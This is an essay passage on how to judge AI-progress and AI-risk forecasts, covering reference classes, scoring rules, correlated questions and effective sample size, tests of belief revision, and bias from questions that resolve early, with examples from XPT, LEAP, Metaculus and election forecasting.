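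A forecaster who can't point to past cases might still ask to be trusted because of a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who has predicted elections very accurately and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record is no reason to believe this, because it doesn't show skill at predicting alien landings. They think every existing record is about as irrelevant to extinction by AI.

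Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's track record would reveal very little about tiny probabilities even if it were relevant. Suppose two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of beating G on the log score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable."

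That conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different sets of questions, so the difference in their scores depends mostly on luck. If both answered the same independent questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If the questions covered only those rare events, about 1,000 would be enough.

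Larger exaggerations are easier still to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, whereas at least one very probably would if 1% were right. Telling one in 10,000 from one in a million by the same method would take about 30,000 events, far more than forecasters of AI have. To test forecasts of extinction by AI this way, the rare events would also have to be similar enough to count together, so the test would still depend on the choice of class.

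Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that scoring rules push estimates of rare risks upwards. They argue that an unsure forecaster should choose a number near the top of their range, because the log score penalizes a mistaken 0% so heavily. But a high estimate isn't necessarily distorted. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5%, the average of the two, and a proper scoring rule gives that answer the best expected score.

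### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in the essay *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argues that people need a way to express their confidence, and that numbers do this better than words such as "unlikely". A probability also doesn't have to show how much information it is based on. A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of heads, and so does a coin known to be biased in an unknown direction.

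This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a probability without a frequency is meaningless, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that people can state such probabilities and ask why a government should act on them. They don't object to these forecasts as academic work, and they accept that companies may find them useful. But they think a government that imposes burdensome rules, such as limits on releasing AI models, owes the public an explanation, and that a forecaster's unexplained judgement doesn't provide one. Alexander's two coins illustrate the difficulty, because someone deciding how much to rely on a 50% forecast would want to know which coin it resembled.

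Hájek's argument applies to both sides. Against Alexander, it implies that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't settle which past events should inform it. It also means that lacking a uniquely correct class can't by itself disqualify a forecast, since car insurance lacks one too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and call the difference "a matter of degree, not kind." Their case therefore depends on how badly the available classes fit and how widely the resulting numbers vary. A government that does nothing about a risk also relies on some judgement of its size, even if nobody states it as a number.

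Defenders of these forecasts also propose judging people on questions about AI that resolve sooner. They argue that if someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, we should trust them less when they dismiss its dangers. These questions are a better comparison than elections, but they test only part of the forecast. A person could predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of very capable systems. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so choosing the most accurate participants would not have settled the disagreement about those risks.

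### How far the argument reaches capability forecasts

Most capability forecasts are much easier to check than forecasts of extinction. For the FrontierMath question, several imperfect reference classes gave estimates within a factor of two of each other after Laplace's correction, and the answer came within a year. Forecasters can build a record on similar questions, and many of the probabilities are large enough for ordinary scores to separate good forecasts from bad ones.

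The argument is stronger against forecasts of AI that can do every job better than people. No earlier technology has done that, and people who forecast benchmark scores accurately may not be any better at forecasting when AI will do it. The results of the AI Digest's survey, for example, gave little reason to trust respondents who expected such AI by 2030 more than those who expected it later.

The Millennium question lay between the two. Experts who thought a Millennium problem would take conceptual breakthroughs did not count it with the competition problems and benchmarks that AI was already solving. Success on those was useful evidence for readers who thought a Millennium problem was just a harder problem of the same kind, but the experts disputed that.

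## How much independent evidence one history gives

Even readers who agree on which forecasts to count together can overestimate how much they can learn from them. The outcomes of AI questions often share causes, so ten questions may provide little more evidence than two or three.

OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, is a good example of a shared cause. Besides its jump on FrontierMath, it raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The model was of a new type, trained to reason at length before answering, so anyone who had underestimated this method was wrong about both mathematics and software.

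Computing power and investment also affect the outcomes of many forecasting questions at once. More money buys more chips, and models trained on more chips usually do better at most tasks. Metaculus warns that a basic mistake about a driver of AI progress, such as access to hardware, can cause errors in forecasts on other AI questions.

A forecaster's own assumptions can also link questions. In the AI Digest's survey, many people thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, because this would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this belief helped make the Cybench forecasts too low and may also have lowered the forecasts for OpenAI's rating of weapons risks.

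### Why more questions stop helping

Suppose a forecaster answers N questions in each of T periods, and we estimate their accuracy from the share they get right. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give the variance of this estimate as

s²(1 − r)/(NT) + s²r/T

Here s² is the variance of a single result, which counts as 1 if the forecaster is right and 0 if not, and r is the correlation between results in the same period. If r is 0, being right on one question gives no information about the others. If r is 1, the forecaster gets every question in a period right or every one wrong. Grimmer and colleagues had elections in mind, with election years as the periods and states as the questions. For simplicity, they assume that r is the same for every pair of questions in a period and that different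 periods are independent.

The term s²(1 − r)/(NT) comes from luck that affects one question at a time, and it shrinks as the number of questions grows. The term s²r/T comes from luck that all the questions in a period share. It doesn't contain N, so only more periods can reduce it. With a single period, it stays at s²r no matter how many questions the forecaster answers.

We can turn this into an effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would carry as much information. When T is 1, the variance simplifies to

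(s²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

The variance for n independent questions would be s²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

As N grows, n approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Correlation | 4 questions | 38 questions | 1,000 questions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

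Suppose a forecaster called 75% of the XPT's 38 resolved questions correctly. If the questions were independent, the margin of error (two standard errors) would be about 14 percentage points, and we could be fairly sure the forecaster wasn't guessing. With a correlation of 0.2 between questions, the margin would be about 41 points, too wide to rule out guessing.

The correlation among the real XPT questions must vary a lot, because a surprise about language models has little to do with the price of hydrogen. Suppose a set of questions covers four unrelated fields, with a correlation of 0.5 within each. Each field is then worth at most two independent questions, and the whole set at most eight. Covering several fields therefore helps us measure someone's general forecasting ability, but it helps much less in measuring how well they forecast AI, since the questions on other fields count only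 to the extent that skill carries over.

### Measured correlations between benchmarks

AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 versions of recent models on twelve benchmarks and found a mean correlation of 0.79. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviewed two earlier studies that found mean correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

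A model's scores on different benchmarks are closely related. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a single capability score, which predicted its benchmark results well. But models still specialize somewhat. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that, once general capability is accounted for, the main remaining pattern is strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which is common in Anthropic's Claude models.

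In the formula, r is the correlation between forecasting results, not between scores, so neither 0.73 nor 0.79 should be put straight into it. As children grow up, their height and vocabulary increase together, but a child who is tall for their age needn't have a large vocabulary for their age. Similarly, newer models do better than older ones on almost every benchmark, and forecasters already expect that. Forecasting errors are correlated only if faster-than-expected progress on one benchmark tends to come with faster-than-expected progress on others.

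Some researchers have tried to remove the general improvement from the scores. Zhu adjusted the scores for each model's release date, which lowered the share of common variation due to the leading factor from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with no drop. Zhu also reports that when Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's size would predict, the mean correlation in an older set of models fell from 0.64 to 0.48. If forecasting results had a correlation of 0.48, a single period could never be worth much more than two independent questions. But these figures are only a rough guide, because they come from comparing models with one another, while most forecasts concern the best score at the end of a year.

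The correlation may also change over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a mean correlation of 0.90 across four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when companies were mostly making the same kind of model larger. Among models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the mean was 0.43. The later figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models, but a training method that helps more with mathematics than with general knowledge would plausibly weaken the correlation between them.

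The AI Digest's survey is more direct evidence, because it compares forecasts with outcomes. The median forecast was about 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 20 points too low on Cybench, 13 points too low on OSWorld and almost exactly right on FrontierMath. Errors this different suggest that the benchmark results didn't all depend on the same chance event.

However, we can't tell from one year how much luck the four forecasts shared. On average, they were about 6.5 points too low. Perhaps 2025 was an unusually fast year for AI, in which case the same forecasters could be too high next time. Or perhaps they habitually expect too little. Either would shift all the errors in the same direction, so we would need outcomes from other years to tell which it was.

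### Four questions or one?

The strength of the evidence from the experts' lead on the XPT's four AI questions depends heavily on the choice of correlation. The questions covered the Olympiad medal and three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages). The probabilities in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute.

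| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the questions were independent, we could multiply the four likelihood ratios, and the result would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If the four were in effect one question, we should count only a typical ratio, about 3 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would now give the experts 98% of their trust in the first case and 74% in the second. Someone who had trusted the superforecasters four times as much would now trust the experts more in the first case, but would still slightly prefer the superforecasters in the second.

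The four questions fall between these extremes. Better language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks, so the questions were clearly related. But the Olympiad medal came later, depended on newer methods and was partly due to an easy set of problems. As a rough shortcut, we can raise the typical ratio for one question to the power of the effective sample size. A correlation of 0.5 makes the four questions equivalent to 1.6 independent ones and gives a ratio of about 5, while a correlation of 0.2 makes them equivalent to 2.5 and gives about 13. Either ratio would be reasonable evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, but much weaker than 65 to 1.

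Multiplying the four probabilities also misrepresents what the forecasters believed. The chance that all four outcomes would happen comes out at about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts. Few superforecasters would have accepted odds that long, because they would have realised that a surprise on one benchmark made surprises on the others more likely. If a single cause had determined all four outcomes, they could have given the combination a probability as high as 2.3%, their figure for the least likely of the four. A tournament could avoid this guesswork by also asking forecasters how likely the outcomes are to happen together.

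Tournament organisers also have to decide how much related questions should count towards a ranking. In 2024, Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox by the end of the year. If the disease spread widely, many answers would be yes, so together the questions were worth more than one independent question but less than 15. Metaculus notes that tournaments on a single topic, such as AI progress, have the same problem by design.

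For a tournament between AI forecasting bots, Metaculus proposed giving each of N logically related yes/no questions a weight of

log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1)

Three questions about whether the same number will exceed 0, 1 and 2 would each have a weight of 0.5, so together they would count as 1.5 questions. A group of 15 would count as 3.75, which would also be its effective sample size if the correlation between questions were about 0.21. Metaculus accepts that such weights are partly subjective, but treating every question as independent is also a choice, and usually a worse one.

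The weights had a large effect on the rankings. One bot rose from 13th to 6th, partly because it had done badly on three related questions about geomagnetic storms, which together now counted as 1.5 questions. Another fell from 18th to 36th, even though it had answered more than 100 questions. For its next tournament, Metaculus planned to set the weights when it published the questions, which would prevent anyone from later choosing weights that favoured a particular bot.

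Recruiting more forecasters adds limited independent evidence, because they all face the same outcomes and tend to make similar mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three AI models from different companies to forecast 568 questions and found a mean correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the effective sample size formula, averaging the three would be equivalent to averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. At a correlation of 0.2, even a huge crowd would be equivalent to fewer than five independent people.

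Part of the 0.77 correlation arises because Spiro measured errors by subtracting the outcome from the forecast. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, even if neither had copied the other or made any particular mistake. The three models probably share weaknesses, since all of them overestimated how often the answer would be yes, but the correlation overstates how similar they are.

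### The example of presidential elections

Grimmer and colleagues used US presidential elections to show how slowly independent evidence accumulates. They asked how many elections a better forecaster would need for a 95% chance of picking more winners than a pundit who flips a coin.

| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
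| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

FiveThirtyEight had called three of the previous four elections correctly, an accuracy of 75%. After one election, a forecaster that accurate has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of someone who guesses by flipping a coin, a 12.5% chance of being behind, and a 50% chance of being tied. These calculations are generous because they assume that the forecaster's skill never changes and that each election is independent of the last.

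Distinguishing between two good forecasters takes far longer. Suppose the favourite has a true 89% chance of winning every election, and one forecaster always says 89% while another says 85%. The forecaster who says 89% gets the better Brier score only if the favourite wins more than 87% of the elections, the midpoint between their forecasts. Grimmer and colleagues found that the more accurate forecaster would need 647 elections, or 2,588 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

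Scoring individual states helps, but less than 51 results per election might suggest. Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and simulated thousands of years of elections from it, keeping the correlations between states. It took 17 to 22 elections to distinguish this perfect forecaster from three real rivals using Brier scores for the states, and 33 to 529 using squared errors in electoral votes. Even 17 elections take 68 years. A forecaster who does better on the average state can also still do worse on the few close states that decide who becomes president.

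The statistician Andrew Gelman, who has worked on *The Economist*'s election forecasts, objected in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* that scoring only the winner discards most of the information, because forecasters also predict the margin. A coin-flipper had an even chance of picking Ronald Reagan in 1984 but would not have predicted his landslide. Gelman adds that forecasts based on conditions such as the state of the economy correctly predicted the winners in 1984, 1988, 1992 and 1996. A coin has a 1 in 16 chance of doing that, so his argument depends mainly on the margins.

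Grimmer and colleagues answered that a forecaster who is right 85% of the time would still need 48 years to beat the coin-flipper. They added that a pundit who knew which elections were obvious would be even harder to beat. Gelman agreed that this pundit, who could repeat the published forecasts, would be harder to beat, but replied that the 85% figure was again based only on wins and losses.

Gelman is right about the coin-flipper. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight pointed out in the same exchange that a random guesser wouldn't know that Wyoming always votes Republican. He suggested a harder baseline, which predicts that each state will vote as it did last time. But both accept that results alone can't show which of several reasonable forecasts is best. Gelman thinks elections can expose very bad forecasts, such as the 99% chance for Clinton in 2016, but that "N is just too small" to choose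 among the rest.

Actual results support this. Over the four elections from 2008 to 2020, forecasts based on polls missed the vote share by 0.9 percentage points on average, and forecasts based on the economy and similar conditions missed by 1.0. The polls did better in the first two elections and worse in the next two, so someone comparing the two methods after the 2012 election would have concluded that polls were more accurate, which did not hold over the following eight years.

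### What carries over to AI

AI forecasters have two advantages over election forecasters. Companies release new models every few months, so AI forecasters don't have to wait four years between results. Many of their questions also have numerical answers, so Gelman's point about margins applies to them.

An exact score gives more evidence than a yes/no result, and how much more depends on the yes/no question. Suppose one forecaster expects a benchmark score of 70% and another expects 60%, both with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the higher forecast is correct. Over a series of similar but independent benchmarks, the better forecaster has a 95% chance of leading after 11 exact scores. Reaching the same 95% chance takes about 17 benchmarks if we record only whether each score passes 65%. It takes well over 100 if the threshold is 85%, because both forecasters expect scores to fall below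 it.

Forecasting many outcomes doesn't remove the luck they share, however. A mistake in the national polls shifts the forecast margin in every state, and an unexpected training method can raise the scores on every benchmark. Conditions also change faster in AI than in elections. Grimmer and colleagues assumed that elections would work the same way for thousands of years. AI benchmarks often become too easy within a few years, and a forecaster who understood how companies improved models in 2023 may not understand how they do it now.

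The Millennium question had only a yes or no answer. Suppose that events like it happen 40% of the time, as Mayland's forecast implied, and that a rival always gives them the median expert's probability of 20.4%. Mayland would need about 70 independent questions for a 95% chance of having the better Brier score. If questions in the same period have a correlation of 0.2, each period gives less evidence than five independent questions would, however many questions it contains. He would therefore need at least 14 periods, which could take 14 years if the shared causes change once a year, and less if they change more often.

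## Asking the same question again and again

Asking Mayland for a new forecast every month would not shorten that wait. He would give about sixty forecasts between 2025 and 2030, but they would all be about the same outcome, whether or not a solution is found.

People repeat forecasting questions in two ways. Some ask a new question of the same form each year, such as what the best score on a benchmark will be next December. The State of AI Report does something similar with its annual predictions, which it grades a year later. Each year brings new outcomes, so luck that affects all of one year's questions starts to average out. Others ask one question repeatedly until it resolves. This adds no outcomes, but it shows how early a forecaster expected the right answer and whether their changes of mind made sense.

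New questions add less evidence if the periods they cover overlap. Suppose that every January someone forecasts how much a benchmark score will rise over the next five years. The forecasts from 2025 and 2026 share four years. If each year's surprises are independent and about equally large, the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.8. Ten such forecasts cover 14 years, which is only enough for two five-year periods that don't overlap.

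Asking about several deadlines at once causes the same problem. GPT-5.2's score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro beat the end-of-2026 forecast that the Forecasting Research Institute had collected from LEAP's experts, and matched their end-of-2030 forecast. Both errors come from the same model's score, so counting them separately counts that model twice.

### Why revisions should be unpredictable

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance today and is sure that they will say 30% next month. They must already have a reason to think the event more likely, so they should say 30% now. More generally, a rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might give later, weighted by how likely they are to give each one:

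p(today) = E[p(later)]

Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The forecaster can expect to change their mind, but not in a particular direction on average.

Gelman (2024), in *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election*, used this property to check an election model. He wrote that a swing from 90% to 10% is possible but should be very unlikely, and that a method that regularly produces such swings has problems. If a forecaster's probabilities are right, events given a 90% chance fail to happen 10% of the time, and those whose forecast later falls to 10% fail to happen 90% of the time. So at most one in nine forecasts of 90% can later fall to 10%, because otherwise more than 10% of the events would fail to happen.

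The property applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as a solution by 2030, but not to a median date. Someone who thinks a milestone has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already, will always have a median about 13.5 years away. Asked in 2020, they would say 2033, and asked in 2025, they would say 2038. Their estimate of the yearly chance hasn't changed, even though they seem to keep postponing the milestone.

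### The movement test

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the martingale property into a test that doesn't require knowing what the forecaster should have believed. They square each change in the forecaster's probability and add up the squares:

movement = Σ (new probability − old probability)²

For a rational forecaster who starts at probability p, the expected movement up to the moment the question resolves is p(1 − p). To see why, look at the total change from p to the final answer, which is 1 or 0. Its square equals the sum of the squared steps plus some terms that multiply one step by another. Those terms average zero, because a later step averages zero whatever the earlier ones were. The expected movement is therefore the expected square of the total change:

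p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

For a starting probability of 20%, this is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. The answer is the same whether the news comes all at once or in a thousand small pieces.

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 20% chance of reaching a milestone within five years, and assumes that the chance of reaching it in any given year is the same as long as it hasn't been reached already. If they update once a year and the milestone isn't reached, their probability falls to 16.3%, then 12.5%, 8.5%, 4.4% and finally zero.

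| What happens | Probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone in year 1 | 4.4% | 0.64 |
| Milestone in year 2 | 4.2% | 0.70 |
| Milestone in year 3 | 4.0% | 0.77 |
| Milestone in year 4 | 3.8% | 0.84 |
| Milestone in year 5 | 3.7% | 0.92 |
| No milestone | 80% | 0.008 |
| Average | | 0.16 |

The forecaster updates perfectly in all of these histories, but the movement is never close to the expected 0.16. 80% of the time it is about a twentieth of that amount, and otherwise it is at least four times that amount.

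Even with only one history, it is possible to identify a forecaster who changes their mind wildly. Augenblick and Rabin derive a formula showing that a rational forecaster who starts at 20% has at most a 5% chance of a movement above 2.18. Exceeding that would take about nine swings between 20% and 70%. There is no similar lower limit. They give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe. Each day without one, an observer's probability that he will win rises by a tiny amount. The probability moves steadily in one direction and the movement is close to zero, but the observer has made no mistake, because each tiny rise was balanced by a small risk that a gaffe would make the probability collapse that day.

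The test becomes useful with many independent questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about 19 questions with forecasts starting at 20%. They applied it to forecasts that more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than there should have been. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Overreacting to news or forgetting what one knew before it arrived causes excess movement, while underreacting reduces movement.

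A forecaster who knows very little can still pass the test by updating correctly from false assumptions about how AI develops, at least until the outcomes are in. Augenblick and Rabin also point out that other tests are better at detecting drift toward a particular answer, which is the pattern people usually notice in forecasts about AI.

### LEAP asks again

In spring 2026, LEAP's organisers asked forecasters how much AI will have affected society by 2040, repeating a question from summer 2025. Forecasters answered on a scale devised by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a level 7 technology ("of the decade"), electricity is level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

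| Group | Average level in 2025 | Average level in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters' final forecast was slightly above the experts' forecast from nine months earlier. If the superforecasters had believed their own figure in 2025, they should have expected the experts to lower theirs towards it as evidence arrived. The experts raised theirs instead. This favours the experts a little, but nobody has observed the outcome, and the superforecasters may have moved towards a mistaken forecast.

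To judge whether these changes are large, we need to know how uncertain people were. Augenblick and Rabin show that we can't call any movement in someone's expected value irrational unless we know the scale. For a forecast like this one, the expected sum of squared changes up to resolution equals the variance of the forecaster's initial distribution. The experts' average distribution in 2026 gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which implies a variance of roughly 1. Their average moved by 0.20, which squared is 0.04, or about 4% of the variance. Nine months is about 5% of the time from 2025 to 2040, so the experts moved about as much as they should have if news arrives at an even rate. By the same rough method, the superforecasters' squared movement was about 17% of their variance, which is a lot for nine months, though news about AI doesn't arrive evenly.

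Individual answers moved much more than the averages. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. For someone whose forecast has a variance of 1, a single change that large is more movement than they should expect in total before 2040. It is unlikely that a quarter of the panel learned that much in nine months, especially since they saw the same events and moved in opposite directions. Many of them probably gave quick answers that would have been different on another day. Averaging removes much of this noise, so the group averages are a better guide to what people learned.

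### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known revision of AI timelines came from two surveys of researchers, 14 months apart. In 2022, the median estimate gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In the October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that date moved to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys.

The 13-year shift is a moderate change in probability. If we again assume that each year has the same chance of bringing the event if it hasn't yet happened, a median of 2060 implies a 37% chance by 2047, so the researchers moved from about 37% to 50%. The square of that change is 0.018, while the expected movement for a forecast that starts at 37% is 0.23. A rational forecaster could easily have moved that far in 14 months, and ChatGPT was a reasonable cause.

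It is less clear how much any individual researcher's forecast changed. According to AI Impacts, the 2022 survey drew on about 700 people who had published at two leading venues, and the 2023 survey drew on 2,778 from six. The questions were mostly identical, but some of the shift could come from the new participants. The wording of a question also affects the answers more than the year in which researchers answered it. When asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, researchers gave a median date of 2116 in 2023, down from 2164 in 2022. The 2023 median for all occupations was 69 years later than the one for all tasks. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the published dates depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

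In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked an earlier group of experts about "high-level machine intelligence", and the median answer gave it an even chance by 2040–2050. Across the three surveys, the date moved later and then earlier again. The surveys used different definitions and asked different people, so we can't learn much from either change about how experts revise their forecasts. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and presents the results under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

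### Bias or news

If forecasters keep revising in the same direction, they may be correcting a bias too slowly, or events may have surprised them several times. When upward and downward revisions are equally likely, a rational forecaster has a 1 in 16 chance of making five consecutive revisions in the same direction. But they often aren't equally likely, as the example of the politician shows, so counting revisions isn't enough to tell whether a forecaster is biased.

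Todd gives the clearest account of a bias. He says he corrected his two mistakes about the trend in AI progress only by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. At first, a forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one was reasonable, because nobody knew whether the new pace would continue. But if he had enough evidence to correct himself sooner, some of his upward revisions were predictable.

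The AI Futures Project's revision of November 2026 looks more like a response to news. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly an AI so good at research that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all expected it to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They name METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single reason. The report surprised them because their own models had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from it.

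But a result that a forecaster gives a 4% chance should occur only once in 25 times, and we would also see this result if the models had been too sure of slow progress. Lifland and colleagues take that possibility seriously and list several ways their model may have been wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many forecasters reconsidering their timelines that month, including Christiano, but they were responding to the same report, so their revisions don't settle whether the models were wrong. If METR's estimate turns out too high, many of them will have to reverse those revisions.

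A crowd's forecast can also drift predictably when no individual is biased. Metaculus's median date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis moved from the 2040s in July 2026 to about 2035 in November. Forecasters may return to the site at different times and update on the same news, so that the median moves a little with each visit, in a direction an observer could have predicted.

Organisers could separate bias from news more directly by asking people what they expect to forecast next year. A panel whose average answer is level 8.06 should expect its next average to be about 8.06. If the panelists expect it to be higher, they should raise their forecasts now. If they don't expect a rise but the average rises anyway, year after year and on questions with different causes, they are probably underreacting to news. LEAP has asked its question about 2040 only twice, so there is only one change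 to examine, which isn't enough to show a pattern.

### When only the early answers are in

Claims that forecasters underestimated AI often rely on forecasts that aren't due yet. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve yes at any time, but usually can't resolve no until 2030. Most of the questions that have resolved by 2026 will therefore have resolved yes.

Suppose forecasters give each of 100 milestones a 20% chance of being reached within five years, and they are perfectly calibrated. After one year, about four milestones have been reached and the other 96 are unresolved. All the resolved forecasts have therefore come true, although the forecasters gave each a 20% chance. The forecasters will look far too cautious until the remaining forecasts reach their deadline.

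Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact chance of each. When evaluated at any time before the last deadline, the forecaster's probabilities seemed too low. Lehmann then looked for the same effect in 435,259 real forecasts from Metaculus on 2,018 events that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of these events had a deadline after that date. One was the Taliban's capture of the presidential palace in Kabul, which had a deadline of September 2026 but happened in 2021.

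Those 35 events made up 1.7% of the total and raised the calibration curve by 1.47 percentage points. For any given forecast, events seemed to happen that much more often than they did when Lehmann left the 35 out. Including them could only raise the curve, because all 35 had happened. The effect is small here because almost all the other questions had reached their deadline. It would be far larger in a set made up mostly of questions about 2030.

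Lehmann's remedy is to exclude every question whose deadline has not passed, even if the answer is known. Metaculus corrects for the bias in its public track record. Excluding these questions leaves good data unused, sometimes for decades. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, and by this rule nobody could grade them until 2038. Lehmann would prefer forecasters to state a probability for each year. Anyone could then check at any time how many of the events expected by then had happened.

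The bias concerns how people select forecasts after the fact. Early answers can also distort what forecasters say beforehand, as Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show. If people receive their score as soon as an event happens, and prefer rewards now to rewards later, an early yes counts for more than a late no. Let q be the forecaster's real probability, e the part of it that falls early, and r the extra weight they give to an early reward. Under the Brier score, their best forecast is

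(q + er)/(1 + er)

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance of happening early and a 10% chance of happening later. If they value an early reward 50% more than a later one, they have an incentive to report 23.8% instead of 20%. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in data from a forecasting tournament that people respond to this incentive. Forecasts of unscheduled events may therefore be too high, even though the questions that resolve early make them look too low.

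### Were AI forecasts really too slow?

Todd argued in October 2026 that almost everyone had underestimated AI, and several of his examples are forecasts for the end of that year or for 2030. We can find out before the deadline that such a forecast was too low, but we have to wait until the deadline to find out that it was too high. The table shows which results in earlier sections have this problem.

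| Forecast that proved too low | Deadline | When AI passed it | Exposed to the bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of seven quantities in the AI Digest's survey | End of 2025 | By the deadline | No |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | End of 2025 | By the deadline | No |
| Revenue of the largest AI company in *AI 2027* | September 2026 | By the deadline | No |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | End of 2026 | By the end of 2025 | Yes |
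| Coding time horizon | End of 2026 | Spring 2026 | Yes |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | July 2026 | Yes |
| FrontierMath score | 2030 | September 2026 | Yes |

Even if LEAP's median forecasts were perfectly calibrated, about half the outcomes would end up above them, and many of those would pass the forecast before the deadline. We should therefore expect a few early passes. To learn more, we would have to count all the forecasts for the end of 2026, including those that AI hasn't passed. Todd's assessment of his own forecasts has the same weakness. He counts two clear misses among his LEAP forecasts for the end of 2026, 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, both too low.

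The bias affects which forecasts we hear about, but not how far off they were, so it can't explain everything in the lower half of the table. Few of the experts can have expected AI to pass their median FrontierMath forecast for 2030 by so much and so early.

Forecasts about the Millennium problem need similar care. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off". If no proof had come by now, nobody would be grading that forecast yet. The earlier comparison between researchers with a median of 2054 and a rival with a median of 2034 avoids this bias because it uses only the probability each gave to a proof by September 2026, but it still relies on a single event that was chosen because it happened.

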